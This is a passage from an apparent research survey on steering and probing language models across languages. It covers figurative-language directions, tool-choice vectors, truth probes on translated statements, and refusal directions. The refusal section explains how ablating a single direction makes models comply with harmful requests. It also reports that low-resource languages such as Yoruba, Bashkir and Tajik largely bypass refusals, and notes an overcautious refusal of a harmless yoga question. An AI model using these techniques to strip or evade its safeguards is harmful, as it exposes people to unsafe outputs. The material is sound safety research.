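Metaphor accounted for about 60% of the average gain, while sarcasm hardly changed. Random directions of the same strength generally left the rate of figurative outputs close to its unsteered level, so disturbing the activations isn't enough to produce the effect. However, steering made the text less coherent. In Qwen3 8B, the share of continuations that were mostly or entirely incoherent rose from 1.5% to 20.9%. If only figurative outputs that were at least partly coherent are counted, the average gain in this model drops from 11.4 points to 9.4.

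### Good sources and good targets

A language can be a good source of steering directions but a poor target for them. In Qwen3 8B, directions from Bengali raised the rate in other languages by an average of 22.6 points across the three figures of speech with data in all six languages, but directions from other languages lowered the rate in Bengali by 0.7 points. German showed the opposite pattern. Its directions raised the rate in other languages by 6.7 points, and directions from other languages raised the rate in German by 19.4 points.

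Part of this contrast arises because German's average as a source includes its near-zero effect on Bengali, while Bengali's average doesn't include Bengali. But leaving Bengali out would raise German's average only to about 9 points.

The gain for Bengali as a target is probably low because the model rarely writes figuratively in Bengali. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B for a figure of speech, it produced one in 21% of cases in Bengali and 66% in German. Ministral 3 8B did so in 61% of cases in Bengali, and in that model directions from other languages raised the Bengali rate by 6 points. So when a direction fails in a low-resource language, it helps to check whether the model can do the task in that language.

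It is less clear why Bengali is such a good source. The examples for each language come from different datasets, so the advantage could be due to the Bengali datasets rather than the language.

Liu and colleagues also averaged the directions from every language except the target. In 15 of 24 combinations of model and target language, this average worked at least as well as the target's own direction. They then removed the component along this average from the target's direction and rescaled the remainder to full length. The remainder worked worse than the original direction in all 24 combinations.

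| Steering in English, Qwen3 8B | Target Behavior Rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2 |
| English direction | 21.9 |
| Average of the other languages | 29.8 |
| Remainder of the English direction | 8.6 |

The part of the English direction that other languages share is therefore the part that steers the model. The result differed for Italian metaphors in the same model, where the remainder raised the rate by 48 points and the average of the other languages raised it by only 28. Either Italian metaphors involve a large interaction, or the Italian dataset has its own confound.

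### Steering with the wrong concept

Each of these directions comes from comparing figurative examples with image captions, so it could partly represent the difference between captions and livelier kinds of writing, which would be much the same in each language. A random-direction control can't reveal this problem, because a random direction contains neither the concept nor the confound. A better control is a direction for a different concept, extracted in the same way.

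Liu and colleagues ran this control with English and Chinese as targets. To steer towards metaphor, for example, they averaged the directions for the other figures of speech from the other languages. The rate was 16.1% without steering, 25.3% with directions for the right figure and 22.8% with directions for the wrong ones. The wrong figures therefore raised the rate by 6.7 points, nearly three quarters of the 9.2-point increase from the right one. Right and wrong figures worked about equally well in Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral, and only the two Qwen models showed a clear advantage for the right one.

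Some overlap is reasonable, since sarcasm often uses irony. But most of what transfers seems to be figurative or expressive writing in general. The transfer test alone would have made it look as if metaphor, idiom and irony had separate directions.

To address the captions, a small follow-up used 50 pairs of sentences in English and 50 in Chinese, all written by DeepSeek. The two sentences in each pair had the same meaning, but one was metaphorical and the other literal, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally". The direction from the English pairs raised the metaphor rate in Chinese from 49% to 83%, and the direction from the Chinese pairs raised it in English from 30% to 83%. So metaphor can transfer between languages without the contrast between genres. However, DeepSeek also screened the examples and judged the results, so the directions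 may represent what DeepSeek typically writes when asked for a metaphor.

### Similar vectors for different tools

Researchers often compare directions by cosine similarity instead of steering with them, and this also requires a wrong-concept control. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how models choose between tools, such as a weather service and a calculator. Each tool's vector is the average activation at the end of the prompt over a few requests that need that tool. Subtracting one tool's vector from another's gives a steering direction. With English requests, steering this way made eight models call the intended tool instead of the original one for 56% to 78% of tool pairs, depending on the model.

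They also computed vectors for five tools from requests in eight languages, including Arabic, Chinese and French. The vectors for the same tool were very similar across languages, but so were the vectors for different tools. A high cosine similarity between the English and French weather vectors is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the weather tool in the same way in both languages.

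The cause is probably the baseline, which a tool vector still contains because it is an average and not a difference. All the prompts have the same instructions and the same list of tools. Suppose this shared part has length 10, each tool adds a vector of length 2, each language adds one of length 1, and all of these are perpendicular. The squared length of each tool vector is then 100 + 4 + 1 = 105, and the cosines between languages are:

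| | With the baseline | Without the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Same tool | 104/105 = 0.99 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Different tools | 100/105 = 0.95 | 0 |

The gap between the two rows is informative, and subtracting the average over all tools makes it much larger. Directions that are already differences have less of this problem. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) found cosines of 0.32 to 0.64 between steering vectors for running code, searching and asking the user. These are still well above the roughly zero cosine expected between two random directions, so the three vectors probably share something like a general tendency to use a tool.

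Laurent and colleagues' sentiment directions need the same comparison. The English and Javanese directions had average cosines of 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the model, but this may be weaker evidence for a shared representation of sentiment than it appears. Gemma's full directions had lengths above 10,000, while the parts used for steering had lengths of only about 500. If the cosines describe the full directions, they mostly measure the similarity of parts that were not used for steering. The same lexicon also rates how exciting or calming each word is. If the English direction for sentiment and the Javanese direction for excitement also had a cosine of 0.9, the similarity would not be specific to sentiment.

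### When the answer stays the same in every language

The tool experiment has another confound that translating the requests doesn't remove. The tool definitions remained in English, so a French request for the weather leads to the same English tool name as an English one. A direction that only made this name more likely would therefore transfer between the two languages.

Wu, Wang and colleagues used English requests to test whether steering affects the choice of tool or only promotes the tool's name. They removed from the steering direction everything that directly raised or lowered the scores of the tool names, then rescaled the rest to its original length. In the last layer, at most two of 210 tool pairs still switched. In the middle layers where steering had its largest advantage over raising the name's score, 92% to 100% of the switches remained. So the same method can promote a word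 in the last layer and affect the choice of tool in the middle layers.

Multiple-choice questions have the same problem, since the answer letters A, B and C stay the same in French. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested for this by keeping the language fixed and changing what the letters stand for. In their dataset of social norms, for example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. Four models chose between A (taboo), B (normal) and C (expected). Subtracting the mean activation for taboo cases from the mean for expected cases gave a direction that should move the judgement from taboo towards expected.

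Gao and colleagues then kept this direction and reassigned the letters:

| Letter | Meaning during extraction | Meaning during the test |
|---|---|---|
| A | Taboo | Expected |
| B | Normal | Taboo |
| C | Expected | Normal |

The direction should now favour A if it represents the judgement, but still favour C, which now means "normal", if it represents the old letter. They measured how much steering changed the difference in log-probability between the favoured answer and the one it should replace, and subtracted the effect of random directions. With the original letters, this change was 4.63. With the letters in the table, it was 3.00 for the old letters and −0.33 for the judgement, averaged over the models and three contrasts between judgements. Over all five possible reassignments, the averages were about 3.4 and 0.3, so most of the apparent control over moral judgement was a preference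 for a letter.

Changing the letters to X, Y and Z, or to numbers, weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The models still tended to favour the third symbol, which replaced C, even when it appeared in a different row. The effect almost disappeared when Gao and colleagues extracted the direction at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the answer options.

The preference for old letters is a common risk in steering, but not a general property of it. When the symbols and the order of the rows also varied, Qwen2.5 7B followed the judgement more than the letter. On a different dataset, in which models rated actions as bad, OK or good, the judgement had a stronger effect than the letter on average in all five reassignments.

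Multiple-choice results can also differ from what a model writes freely. A published refusal direction greatly increased Llama 2's preference for the refusing option, but Gao and colleagues found no increase in refusals in open-ended answers. Tests of refusal directions across languages should therefore look at the responses themselves.

Translating the scenario changes its wording but not the letters, so it complements reassigning the letters, which keeps the wording the same. A crossed design could do both. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* suggests swapping the labels when extracting the direction, so that any preference for a label cancels out, as the language effect does in a crossed design.

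The effect of steering can also depend on which answer the model preferred beforehand. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a fixed direction, built to favour correct answers, favoured whichever answer Gemma 3 4B already gave the higher probability, so it reinforced wrong answers as well as correct ones. If this holds across languages, the same direction could seem to represent correctness in English and its opposite in Swahili, only because the model starts with more wrong answers in Swahili.

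### How units and strength create apparent effects

Comparing languages also requires steering them equally hard, and using the same multiplier, such as 0.5, in each language doesn't guarantee this. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, demonstrated the problem by comparing models of different sizes. To steer towards Paris, for example, they subtracted the mean activation on neutral sentences from the mean activation on sentences about Paris, then added the scaled difference to the activations on neutral prompts. When they used the same layer and multiplier in every model, the probability of the target word rose more in larger Qwen3 models, which made the ability to be steered appear to emerge with size.

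However, the same multiplier produced a different relative strength in each model, with the added vector ranging from 12% to 27% of the activation's length. Measuring only the probability of the target's first token and using a fixed layer and strength for every model also contributed to the trend. Correcting any one of these three problems removed the trend. With all three corrected, steering worked at every model size, and its effect grew by 0.31 for each doubling in size. The 95% confidence interval was −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate trend is still possible.

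Wu, Zhao and Chen recommend expressing steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length, and choosing the layer and strength using concepts that are not in the test. They also require that a Paris direction raise the probability of words about Paris relative to words about Tokyo, that a Tokyo direction do the reverse, and that random directions do neither. The Tokyo direction is another wrong-concept control, for detecting a vector that merely makes the model write about cities.

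Differences in resource level could produce the same artefact as differences in model size, making a concept seem less shared in low-resource languages. Laurent and colleagues found that the pooled sentiment direction in Gemma had a length of about 5,000, compared with about 2,000 for the Javanese one. A steering strength that suits English may therefore be too high for Javanese. Liu and colleagues handled this better by scaling each direction to the typical length of activations on prompts in the target language.

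Even with comparable units, testing a single strength can mislead, because the effect usually rises and then falls as strength increases. When Liu and colleagues used an English direction to steer Qwen3 8B towards English metaphors, the metaphor rate rose from 35% without steering to 65% at strength 1, then fell to 46% at strength 2, where most of the text was incoherent. If the effect peaks at a lower strength in Bengali than in English, a test at strength 1 would underestimate transfer to Bengali. Testing several strengths in each language would show whether this happens.

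The effects of ablation also depend on how researchers choose the components. Wu, Zhao and Chen ablated the neurons most important for Chinese or English and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text in each language. When they ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's predictions, ablating the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the English neurons clearly harmed English more than Chinese in only five. When they ranked neurons by how strongly they responded to each language, both effects were clear in seven of nine models. The way researchers chose components may therefore partly explain why earlier experiments found that models lose little English when components specific to it are ablated.

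## Probing for factual truth in translated statements

"Lyon is in France" is true in every language. Factual truth is therefore easier to preserve in translation than sentiment or metaphor, which can depend on the translator's choice of words. Minimal pairs are also simple to make, because replacing "France" with "Spain" makes the sentence false and leaves the rest of it unchanged. Researchers have translated sets of true and false statements, trained probes on a model's activations for them, and compared the results across languages.

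### Truth directions in English

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built the English datasets behind much of this work. Each dataset follows one template, such as "The city of Paris is in France" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They ran Llama 2 models on the statements, recorded the activation at the full stop, and took the difference of means between true and false statements as a truth direction. To check that it wasn't specific to a topic, they tested it on other datasets, including one about the meanings of Spanish words. (Those statements are English sentences about Spanish, not translation pairs.)

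They also steered Llama 2 13B while it labelled the statements about Spanish words as TRUE or FALSE. Adding a direction computed from statements about cities moved its answers on false statements 85% of the way to its usual answers on true ones. Subtracting the direction moved its answers on true statements 97% of the way to its usual answers on false ones.

A probe for truth may instead pick up plausibility, since a true statement is usually also the more probable text. Negation separates the two because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Truth and probability correlated at 0.85 for the plain city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones, so plausibility can't explain a direction that separates true from false statements in both sets.

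Whether a truth direction works on both plain and negated statements depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain city statements in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on negated ones. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). At layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements, but their AUROC on negated ones was close to 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both. The early probes seem to detect whether the city and the country belong together. Such a probe could transfer between languages just as well as a truth probe does, because Paris and France belong together in Spanish too.

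### City statements in 16 languages

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, used Google Translate to put the 1,496 city statements into 15 languages. For each language and model, they trained a separate probe on 80% of the statements and tested it on the rest. The table shows the accuracy (%) for some of the languages in the two largest of their five models:

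| Language | Gemma 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99 | 99 |
| French | 99 | 98 |
| Indonesian | 99 | 97 |
| Russian | 93 | 88 |
| Chinese | 76 | 88 |
| Burmese | 81 | 44 |
| Hindi | 76 | 50 |
| Tamil | 70 | 39 |
| Oriya | 54 | 45 |

The 39% for Tamil is too far below 50% to be chance, because with about 300 test statements the standard error is 3 points. A likely cause is that the probe memorized city names. Suppose the dataset has one true and one false statement about each city. If the true statement about Lyon is in the training set and the false one is in the test set, a probe that associates Lyon with "true" will misclassify the false one. A probe may rely on surface form like this when it finds no truth signal.

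The scores may be low because the model hasn't learned the facts, doesn't recognize a city's name in Tamil script, or was given a poor translation. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tries to rule out unfamiliar text as the explanation for a similar drop. Probes trained and tested on French and Spanish machine translations of statements about six topics separated true from false less well than probes on the English originals. Yet Llama 3.1 8B predicted the translations at least as well as the originals, as measured by perplexity. However, perplexity is an average over tokens. If French words split into more tokens than English ones, and the later pieces are easy to predict, the average can stay low even though the model is worse at French.

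Li and colleagues also compared the probes' directions. In Qwen 1.8B, the German and French directions had cosines above 0.6 with the English one across most layers, while those for Tamil, Telugu and Oriya were typically below 0.3. They measured these cosines on hotel reviews that they had labelled by sentiment, but they report the same pattern for the city statements. The low cosines add little evidence beyond the low accuracies, because a probe that performs at chance has learned mostly noise, and noise in two languages will point in different directions.

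Training a probe in one language and testing it in another would be more informative. *CrossHallu* (2026) does this between English and Arabic for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model produces itself, and reports that transfer is feasible in some of its six models. Hallucination is harder to preserve in translation than truth. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) translates questions and answers into French, Bangla and Amharic and keeps the English labels. A wrong answer is still wrong in Amharic, but the model never produced the Amharic text, so the label no longer describes the model's own output.

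### Truth that the model encodes but doesn't use

A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the truth value when it answers, just as a model can recognize a harmful request and still answer it. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared probes with the model's own answers, using 750 true and 750 false claims in eight languages from BMLAMA-53, a multilingual collection of facts. Each false claim has the wrong object, as in "Croatia shares border with Bulgaria".

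Ahmad and colleagues gave eight models each claim with an instruction in the same language to answer TRUE or FALSE, and scored the claim by the model's preference for TRUE over FALSE. For each language, they also trained a probe on half of the claims and tested it on the other half, using the best layer. The largest difference between the probe and the model's own answers was for Arabic in Llama 3B, where the probe had an AUROC of 0.871 and the answers had 0.523, barely better than guessing.

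On average, the models' answers scored 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages, a gap of 0.046 before rounding. The probes scored 0.935 and 0.910, a gap of 0.026. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this smaller gap to weaker encoding outside English. They attribute the remaining 0.021 to models making poorer use of what they encode. Applying the same calculation to each model gives:

| Model | English lead in answers | Weaker encoding | Poorer use |
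|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.116 | 0.030 | 0.087 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.130 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.014 | 0.051 | −0.037 |
| Llama 70B | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

Llama 3B and Mistral 7B account for about 90% of the total in the last column. In the three largest models, poorer use of encoded knowledge explains almost none of the gap or has the opposite sign. So failure to use encoded knowledge seems to be mainly a problem for small models, at least for simple claims like these.

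The probe is also trained on 750 labelled claims, an advantage the model lacks, which may be why it beats the model's answers by 0.066 even in English. The calculation allows for this advantage only if the labels help equally in every language. The answer words were also the English TRUE and FALSE in every language, so Llama 3B may have classified some Arabic claims correctly internally but failed to output the matching English word.

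A technical fault can also make a model appear to lack knowledge. DeepSeek's tokenizer initially discarded all non-Latin text, which left the Chinese prompts empty and gave an AUROC of 0.501. After Ahmad and colleagues fixed the fault, the AUROC rose to 0.855.

### Rotating Arabic activations towards English

Ahmad and colleagues' second experiment gives better evidence that models have unused knowledge. Their method, RoSh, changes the activation h for an Arabic claim as follows:

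h → (h − Arabic mean)R + English mean

R is the rotation (or reflection) that best maps the Arabic activations onto the English activations for the same claims, similar to the one Zhou and colleagues fitted between separate models. Applying R at up to three layers raised the AUROC of Llama 3B's Arabic answers from 0.523 to 0.841. Across all models and languages other than English, the average rose from 0.823 to 0.859. Fitting R on mismatched claims instead lowered the average to 0.621, so the improvement depends on pairing each claim with its own translation.

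A rotation can't add information about a particular claim, so the Arabic activations must have already contained information about the answer in a form that the later layers didn't use. But this information may not be knowledge of the fact. The English activations partly encode the model's English answers, so fitting R to them is a little like training a probe with those answers as labels. The rotation could then pick up anything in the Arabic claims that predicts the answers, including cues in the wording.

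Such cues are plausible here because all 1,500 claims come from 18 templates, and nearly three quarters are about twin cities, shared borders or official languages. If some languages appear as the "official language" mostly in false claims, a probe could learn to label claims containing their names as false without using any facts about the countries. Since every translation keeps the same subject and object, the cue would be present in all eight languages. Ahmad and colleagues don't report how well a classifier could do from the text alone.

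### The wording-only floor

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) made this comparison for Marks and Tegmark's datasets. Garg trained simple classifiers on n-grams, which are short sequences of characters or words, without using a language model's activations. A probe has to be more accurate than these classifiers before its score is evidence that the activations contain more than surface patterns in the wording.

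For the plain city statements, the floor was 46%, about what guessing would give, which is reassuring about Li and colleagues' high scores, at least in English. For "x is larger than y", the floor was 99%. A sentence that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is nearly always true, so a classifier can do well by learning which number words tend to come first in true statements. A probe's 99% accuracy on this dataset would therefore be almost no evidence that it detects truth.

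Testing on a different dataset is more informative, because the wording cues may no longer apply. Garg trained the classifiers on the same data as Marks and Tegmark's probes and compared their accuracy (%) on the new dataset:

| Training data | Test data | Floor | Llama 2 13B probe | Llama 2 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English word meanings | 49 | 97 | 97 |
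| Cities, plain and negated | Negated word meanings | 50 | 96 | 99 |
| Cities, plain | Cities, negated | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0 | 7 | 55 |

In the first row, the wording of number comparisons doesn't help the classifier judge whether *nariz* means "nose", so it can only guess. The probes cover 94% of the distance between the floor and a perfect score. The second row also addresses plausibility, which n-grams are poorly suited to detect. For negated word meanings, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89, so a probe for plausible text would have been wrong most of the time.

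The last row has a floor of 0% because the cue reverses. "Ninety-five is larger than twelve" is true, but "Ninety-five is smaller than twelve" is false, so a classifier that has learned to label statements with a high first number as true gets every answer wrong. The 13B probe scores 7%, close to this floor. Its direction contains a lot of information about the numbers, but mostly about which one is larger, or something similar, rather than whether the statement is true.

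A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose truth adds t along one axis of the activations, and a larger first number adds k along another. In the "larger than" dataset, true statements have the larger number first, so the difference of means is (t, k). In the "smaller than" dataset it is (t, −k). The dot product of the two is

(t, k) · (t, −k) = t² − k²

If k is bigger than t, the first direction ranks the second dataset backwards, as in the 13B model. If they are about equal, accuracy is close to chance, which would explain the 70B model's 55%. Training on equal amounts of both datasets cancels the cue, giving (t, 0). This is the crossed design from the first section, with "larger" and "smaller" in place of English and French.

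Translation wouldn't have removed this confound, because a high first number also makes "is larger than" more likely to be true in French. If the model represents "ninety" and *quatre-vingt-dix* as the same quantity, a probe that detects only a high first number would transfer from English to French almost perfectly.

An n-gram floor wouldn't reveal the problem in that test either. An n-gram classifier trained on English number words would learn little that applies to French ones, so it would score near 50% and make the probe's transfer look impressive. Computing the floor within each language could reveal the cue, as could translating the French test statements back into English before classifying them. Reversing the comparison within one language is a stronger test, because truth and the cue then predict opposite answers.

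### How well truth survives translation

All of these comparisons assume that translation preserves a statement's truth value. Translations of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions, provide some evidence on this. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) had the benchmark translated into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque twice, once by professionals and once by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Six chat models answered both versions, and another model judged whether the answers were truthful.

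The averages were nearly identical. In Spanish, 72.2% of answers were truthful with the professional translation and 71.3% with the machine translation. In Basque, the figures were 55.1% and 56.1%. However, about 100 answers per comparison, or 12%, received a different label. Calvo Figueras and colleagues found no pattern in these cases, and a synonym was often enough to change the answer in either direction.

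A model can change its answer even when both versions are correct, so this is not an error rate for the translations. It does mean that machine translation is safer for comparing averages than for comparing individual items. For example, Ahmad and colleagues report that 15.7% of the claims their models judged correctly in English were misjudged in translation. The models might also have misjudged some of these claims if they had been reworded in English. Machine translation may also be less reliable for languages such as Oriya, where tools are weaker, and for text that researchers assemble from templates. The Polish claims in BMLAMA-53 contain phrases like *z Bułgaria*, where the grammar requires *z Bułgarią*. This error affects true and false claims alike, so it should mostly become part of the language effect.

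Some questions are difficult even for professional translators. They changed "What did 'coma' originally stand for?" to ask what it stood for *in English*, because the false answer is an English acronym. They translated most proverbs literally. A literal translation of a question about the benefits of eating an apple a day has the same correct answer, but the model may no longer associate the question with the saying that suggests the wrong one.

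Other questions depend on place or time. An earlier analysis of TruthfulQA classed 288 of the questions as universal, such as why chameleons change colour, and the other 529 as dependent on context or time. The 529 include one about what it is illegal to do to a flag in the US, and its answer could change with the law. The translators kept the American setting instead of adapting it to each country, so the correct answers stayed the same. Restricting a dataset to universal questions would reduce the risk of wrong labels but make the test easier, since the chat models answered these questions more truthfully in every language. Another option is to state the place and date. "The emergency number is 911" is true for most American readers, but its French translation is false for a reader in Paris unless the country is stated.

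## The refusal direction in high-resource and low-resource languages

Unlike the truth of a statement, whether a request is refused can change with translation, because it depends on the model as well as the request. For example, a chat model may refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in Yoruba. Researchers therefore measure how often the model refuses in each language and whether a direction found in one language controls refusals in another.

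### One direction in English

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful instructions from collections written to test safety training and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. They subtracted the model's mean activations on the harmless instructions from its mean activations on the harmful ones, which gave several candidate directions. They kept the one that affected refusals most without changing the model's other behaviour much.

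Before any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction, the models refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Removing the direction did little damage to other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than 2 points. Scores on TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to what models refuse to discuss.

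The refusal direction is named for what it does, and Arditi and colleagues note that it could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Their claim about a single direction applies mainly to refusals on safety grounds. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those for requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities, and found distinct directions for them. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that even five directions together didn't fully capture refusal in more general contexts.

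### PolyRefuse and the claim of universality

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, used Google Translate to put Arditi and colleagues' prompts into 13 more languages. They call the result PolyRefuse. To see how safe the models were to begin with, they gave three of them 572 harmful requests in each language, translated the responses back into English, and had a classifier called WildGuard judge whether the model had complied. The table shows compliance rates (%) for some of the languages:

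| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Wang and colleagues call a language "safety-aligned" if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Yoruba clearly doesn't meet this definition. Among the other languages, compliance rates don't closely match resource level, since all three models complied with harmful requests more often in Korean than in Polish.

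Ablating the English refusal direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in every safety-aligned language and in every model tested, across four model families. Wang and colleagues then extracted directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts and ablated each in three models. Compliance approached or exceeded 90% in all the safety-aligned languages, whichever direction they ablated. Adding a direction from English, German or Thai brought compliance close to zero in most languages.

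Yoruba was a partial exception. Ablating the English direction in Gemma raised compliance from 57% to 87%, but adding it lowered compliance only from 58% to 28%. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal is hard to induce or remove in a language where the model has no concept of safety alignment. That conclusion seems too strong, because adding the English direction still halved compliance.

The directions from different languages were also nearly parallel. In Llama, their cosine similarity was consistently high around the layer each came from. By contrast, the Gemma feature in an informal experiment predicted refusal in English but the opposite in Japanese. A direction can evidently be more stable across languages than a single feature.

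Other kinds of model and intervention gave similar results. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that refusal directions transferred from English to Chinese and vice versa in a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) identified individual neurons associated with safety in English and found that increasing their activity reduced harmful responses in several languages.

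### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so PolyRefuse can't show whether other low-resource languages behave the same way. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian written in Cyrillic). On a common scale of language resources from 0 to 5, Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1, Yoruba is in class 2, and Belarusian and Thai are in class 3.

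Ivanova repeated Wang and colleagues' procedure on Qwen2.5 14B. Without any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova calls Belarusian "partially aligned", but its compliance rate is close to those for Thai and Korean in the smaller Qwen model.

These baselines make the effects of ablation hard to compare. Compliance can rise by 95 points in English but by only 8 in Tajik. Ivanova therefore divides the change in compliance by the largest possible increase:

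corrected effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

A corrected effect of 1 means that ablation removed every remaining refusal, and 0 means that it did not change compliance. When Ivanova ablated the Bashkir direction on Bashkir requests, compliance fell from 0.88 to 0.72, so the corrected effect is (0.72 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88), or about −1.3.

The effect can be below −1 because it is measured relative to the number of requests the model initially failed to comply with, and ablation can add more refusals than that. In Bashkir, the model initially failed to comply with about 69 of the 572 test requests, and ablation added about 90 refusals, so the effect was −90/69, or about −1.3. The highest possible effect is 1, which would mean ablation removed all 69 refusals, while the lowest possible for Bashkir is about −7.

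The next table gives Ivanova's compliance rates (%) for every combination, with the corrected effect in brackets:

| Direction ablated | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 (1.0) | 99.8 (1.0) | 97.7 (0.8) | 99.1 (0.9) |
| Belarusian | 93.2 (0.9) | 95.5 (0.9) | 89.5 (0.1) | 96.5 (0.6) |
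| Bashkir | 5.9 (0.0) | 43.9 (0.3) | 72.2 (−1.3) | 84.6 (−0.9) |
| Tajik | 33.2 (0.3) | 71.9 (0.6) | 88.6 (0.1) | 92.0 (0.0) |

The English direction works in all four languages, and the Belarusian direction works in all but Bashkir, where its effect is too small to distinguish from zero. The correction shows that the Tajik direction's high raw rates on Bashkir and Tajik requests, 89% and 92%, are almost the same as with no intervention.

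Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions fail to reliably change refusals in any of the languages. This is right for requests in Bashkir and Tajik but too strong for those in English and Belarusian. The Tajik direction removed about 63% of the refusals in Belarusian, raising compliance from a baseline of 25% to between 68% and 76% (95% confidence interval). The English and Belarusian results are also more trustworthy, since the model refused hundreds of requests in each of those languages at baseline but only about 46 in Tajik.

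This result doesn't prove that the Tajik direction represents refusal, because Belarusian refusals may be easy to disrupt. Even the Bashkir direction, which had almost no effect in English, raised compliance in Belarusian by 19 points. Ablating random directions would show how much of the increase comes from disrupting the model in general.

### Adding the English direction

When a direction is added to restore refusals, the correction has to divide the drop in compliance by the starting compliance rate, which is the most that compliance can fall. Adding the English direction in Qwen lowered compliance from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. These are relative reductions of about 96% in Belarusian and 53% in both Bashkir and Tajik. The relative reduction for Yoruba in Gemma, calculated from Wang and colleagues' figures, is 52%.

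So the English direction works fairly well in languages where the model hardly refuses on its own. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) similarly reports restoring refusals in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba using only English activations, in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. However, it found that transfer fails when the rate before steering is below 15%, where little remains to improve, and reverses when the rate is above 60%. If these are rates of harmful answers, the upper limit isn't universal, since steering helped in Ivanova's tests in Bashkir and Tajik despite much higher rates.

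In *BabelSteering*, Stein, Meier and colleagues (2026) also propose using English steering vectors for multilingual safety alignment. The method is appealing in practice because it needs no harmful prompts in the target language. But steering can also make a model refuse too much, as the yoga example shows. An evaluation should therefore check that the model still answers harmless requests in Hausa or Tajik, as well as whether it complies with fewer harmful ones.

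### Why a language can be a good target and a poor source

As with figurative language, a direction extracted from one language can work on requests in another language that doesn't yield a good direction itself. An English refusal direction works on Bashkir requests as long as the model can refuse when its activations are pushed the right way. Extracting a good direction from Bashkir also requires the model to respond differently to harmful and harmless Bashkir requests.

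Suppose, for example, that activations have two dimensions and refusal lies along the first. Harmful English requests add (2, 0), while harmful Bashkir requests, which the model barely recognizes as harmful, add only (0.2, 0). If noise in the averages adds (0, 0.5) to both estimates, the English direction becomes (2, 0.5), whose cosine with the true refusal direction is 0.97. The Bashkir direction becomes (0.2, 0.5), which is mostly noise and has a cosine of only 0.37. The English direction could still cause refusals in Bashkir.

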